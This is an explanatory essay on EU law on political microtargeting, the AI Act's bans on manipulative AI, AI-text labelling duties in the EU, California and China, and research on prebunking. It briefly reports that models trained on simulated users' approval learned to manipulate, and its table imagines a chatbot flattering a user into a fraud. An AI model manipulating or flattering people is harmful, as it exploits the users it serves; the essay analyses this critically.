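A campaign that did what Cambridge Analytica said it did would now break EU law if it used the profiles for online political adverts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which has applied in full since October 2025, covers adverts by or for political actors, and also adverts by anyone else that aim to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. An advertiser may use personal data to choose who sees an online political advert only under three conditions:

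1. The organisation that controls the data collected it from the person directly, so it can't buy data from a broker.
2. The person has given explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting doesn't involve profiling with specially protected data, such as data about someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sex life.

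The third condition applies even if people consent or the advertiser is only guessing. For example, profiling that infers people's religion from the pages they visit counts as profiling by religion. The regulation also bans targeting people who are at least a year below voting age.

Personality isn't on the list of protected data. A narcissism score might count as health data if the advertiser treated it as a sign of a personality disorder, but an ordinary questionnaire score probably wouldn't. A party could therefore ask people to take a personality test, get their explicit consent, and send status appeals to those who scored high on narcissism. It would have to disclose which groups it had targeted, what kinds of data it had used and whether it had used AI. Not many parties would want to publish this with an advert, and few voters would agree to take the test, so the consent rule probably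 stops most secret trait matching in political adverts.

The rule doesn't stop a chatbot from adapting to someone who reveals their vanity in conversation, and it doesn't cover adverts for products such as bicycles. It also does little about fake accounts, which post without buying adverts.

Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Writing for Google, Kroeber-Riel (2024) argued in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, that there was no dependable data on local elections across 27 countries, and that official guidance might arrive only months before the rules took effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected more to the limits on targeting, which it said would make adverts less relevant to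 viewers. Meta stopped delivering political adverts in the EU on 6 October 2025.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the limits on targeting drove the platforms out. The group, which campaigns for open political advertising, thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the law had required only transparency and checks on advertisers. This explanation fits Meta's reasons better than Google's, since Google would still have had to work out which adverts were political.

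The group also argues that the withdrawal helped the far right. In the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election, political actors spent about €14 million on online adverts. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of this, or roughly €385,000, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. Parties that had relied on adverts lost them, while the AfD kept its large unpaid audience on social media. The argument is plausible, but the spending figures don't measure how many votes the adverts won. *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account of the campaigns in eastern Germany. They seem to have become more varied without adverts, but social media algorithms, which reward populism, now matter more.

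The bans also fail to stop some political adverts. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising on Meta, and reported that Meta rejects such adverts when someone alerts it to them.

Civil liberties groups object to the loss of speech. Liberties' *Google's Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online* argues that Google's decision will significantly restrict people's access to diverse political debate. The strongest reply is that the regulation restricts the use of personal data, not the content of adverts. Candidates can still post whatever they like, and can buy adverts that don't use personal data from anyone willing to sell them. However, the freedom to buy adverts is much less useful now that Google and Meta have stopped selling political ones.

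The EU is still adjusting the system. A public archive of online political adverts opened as a voluntary pilot on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The archive will be of limited use if the largest sellers have no adverts to put in it. The European Commission also arranged a meeting for 4 November to review early experience and make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

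### Whether the AI Act bans dark-trait appeals

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or techniques that people can't consciously perceive. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

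*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the Act's prohibitions, though only the courts can settle what they mean. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. One example is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to them, to the point of causing significant harm. An appeal to dark personality traits can therefore be a manipulative technique. The guidelines add that advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and that personalised advertising is lawful if it doesn't subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

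The table applies the test to three invented cases.

| Case | Manipulative technique? | Decision seriously impaired? | Significant harm? | Banned under (a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advert tells status-hungry readers that a good bicycle gets noticed | Probably not, if the appeal is open | No | No | No |
| A campaign secretly profiles vengeful voters and promises them revenge | Probably | Doubtful, if few of them change their vote | Doubtful | Probably not |
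| A chatbot flatters a grandiose user into putting his savings into a fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes, financial | Very probably |

The political case is the hardest. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention broader harm to society mainly as an addition to these. A vote for the wrong candidate is hard to fit into that list. The measured effects of matched messages are also small, so an authority would struggle to show that a message had seriously impaired anyone's decision.

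Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate people because its training rewarded manipulation, even if nobody intended it. Williams and colleagues produced this fault when they trained models on simulated users' approval. A system could still fall outside the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the developer had taken appropriate precautions.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Personality isn't on this list, and according to the guidelines, (b) doesn't cover other vulnerable groups. The guidelines specifically exclude grievances and loneliness, which anyone may experience, although exploiting them may fall under (a). The same reasoning should apply to vanity and greed. A diagnosed personality disorder might conceivably count as a disability, since the term includes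 long-term mental impairments, but a high score on a dark-trait questionnaire isn't a diagnosis.

Even for people whom (b) protects, it applies only if they face significant harm. The hard-up airline passenger in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues stood to lose $270 by taking the voucher. Serious debt can count as a specific economic situation, but that loss may be too small to count as significant harm.

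The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. This protects lawful persuasion, since a vague ban on manipulation could threaten any emotional speech or clever advert, but it also means that the bans don't cover most appeals to dark traits. Consumer law covers some of these appeals, because it forbids misleading and aggressive selling whether or not it causes significant harm, but it doesn't apply to politics.

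### Duties to mark AI text

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark their systems' output, including text, so that software can recognise it. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it for readers, and chatbots must be identified as machines. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a wider amendment of the Act gave developers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market. The marking duty now applies to both old and new systems.

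A publisher doesn't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and a developer doesn't have to mark the results of ordinary editing help. The exception for publishers is sensible for newspapers, but a propaganda site with an invented editor may claim it too. Authorities would then have to show that the editor didn't exist, which would itself be good grounds for acting against the site.

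A code of practice tells companies how to comply. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says that signing is voluntary. One section covers how developers mark and detect AI output, and the other how publishers label it. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the code has since been formally found adequate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. Some people claimed that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts rejected the claim.

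California's AI Transparency Act applies to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further than the EU's or California's rules.

| | EU, Article 50 | California, AI Transparency Act | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers AI text? | Yes | No, only images, video and audio | Yes |
| Hidden mark in the output | Required | Required | Required |
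| Label that people can see | Required for deepfakes and for text on matters of public interest | Developers must offer users the option | Required for most output that could mislead the public |
| Duty on platforms to check posts | None in Article 50 | From 2027, to show users any origin data they find | Must look for hidden marks and label suspected AI content |
| Start | August 2026 | August 2026, after a delay | September 2025 |

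California's law is nearly irrelevant to text disinformation, but its narrow scope is an advantage in American courts, which are wary of laws that compel or restrict speech. China's rules are the hardest to evade because platforms must look for undeclared AI content. But the rules also give the state another reason to have companies inspect what people write, which is a serious drawback in a country that censors political speech.

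### Warning people and teaching them the tricks

The remaining measures try to make readers harder to manipulate, and restrict nobody's speech. One is to tell people that a message was chosen to suit them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that matched political adverts kept their advantage despite the warnings. Telling people also made no detectable difference in the test by Matz and colleagues. Disclosure under the EU's advertising regulation may therefore help journalists and researchers more than it helps readers.

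People are better at spotting adverts aimed at their personality when they have just thought about it. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 828 people in total. Completing a short questionnaire about a personality trait improved people's ability to identify the adverts aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points. Reading a description of the trait didn't help. The effect is large, but the experiments did not cover dark traits or show that people who notice a targeted advert will resist it. Someone high in narcissism, for example, might recognise flattery and still be persuaded by it.

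Another approach, often called prebunking or inoculation, teaches people to recognise common manipulation techniques before they meet them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. In six controlled experiments, the videos made people better at recognising the techniques. The researchers then showed two of the videos as adverts on YouTube and asked some viewers a test question within a day. The share who answered correctly was about five percentage points higher than in a control group. A view cost as little as five cents, so each extra correct answer cost about a dollar.

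Training people to spot misinformation is inexpensive, but answering test questions correctly is only a modest gain, and the effect fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 participants over time. Text and video lessons could still work a month later, while the effects of games faded sooner. Reminders helped people remember what they had learned. Some of the apparent benefit may also be general suspicion. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed studies of such games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones.
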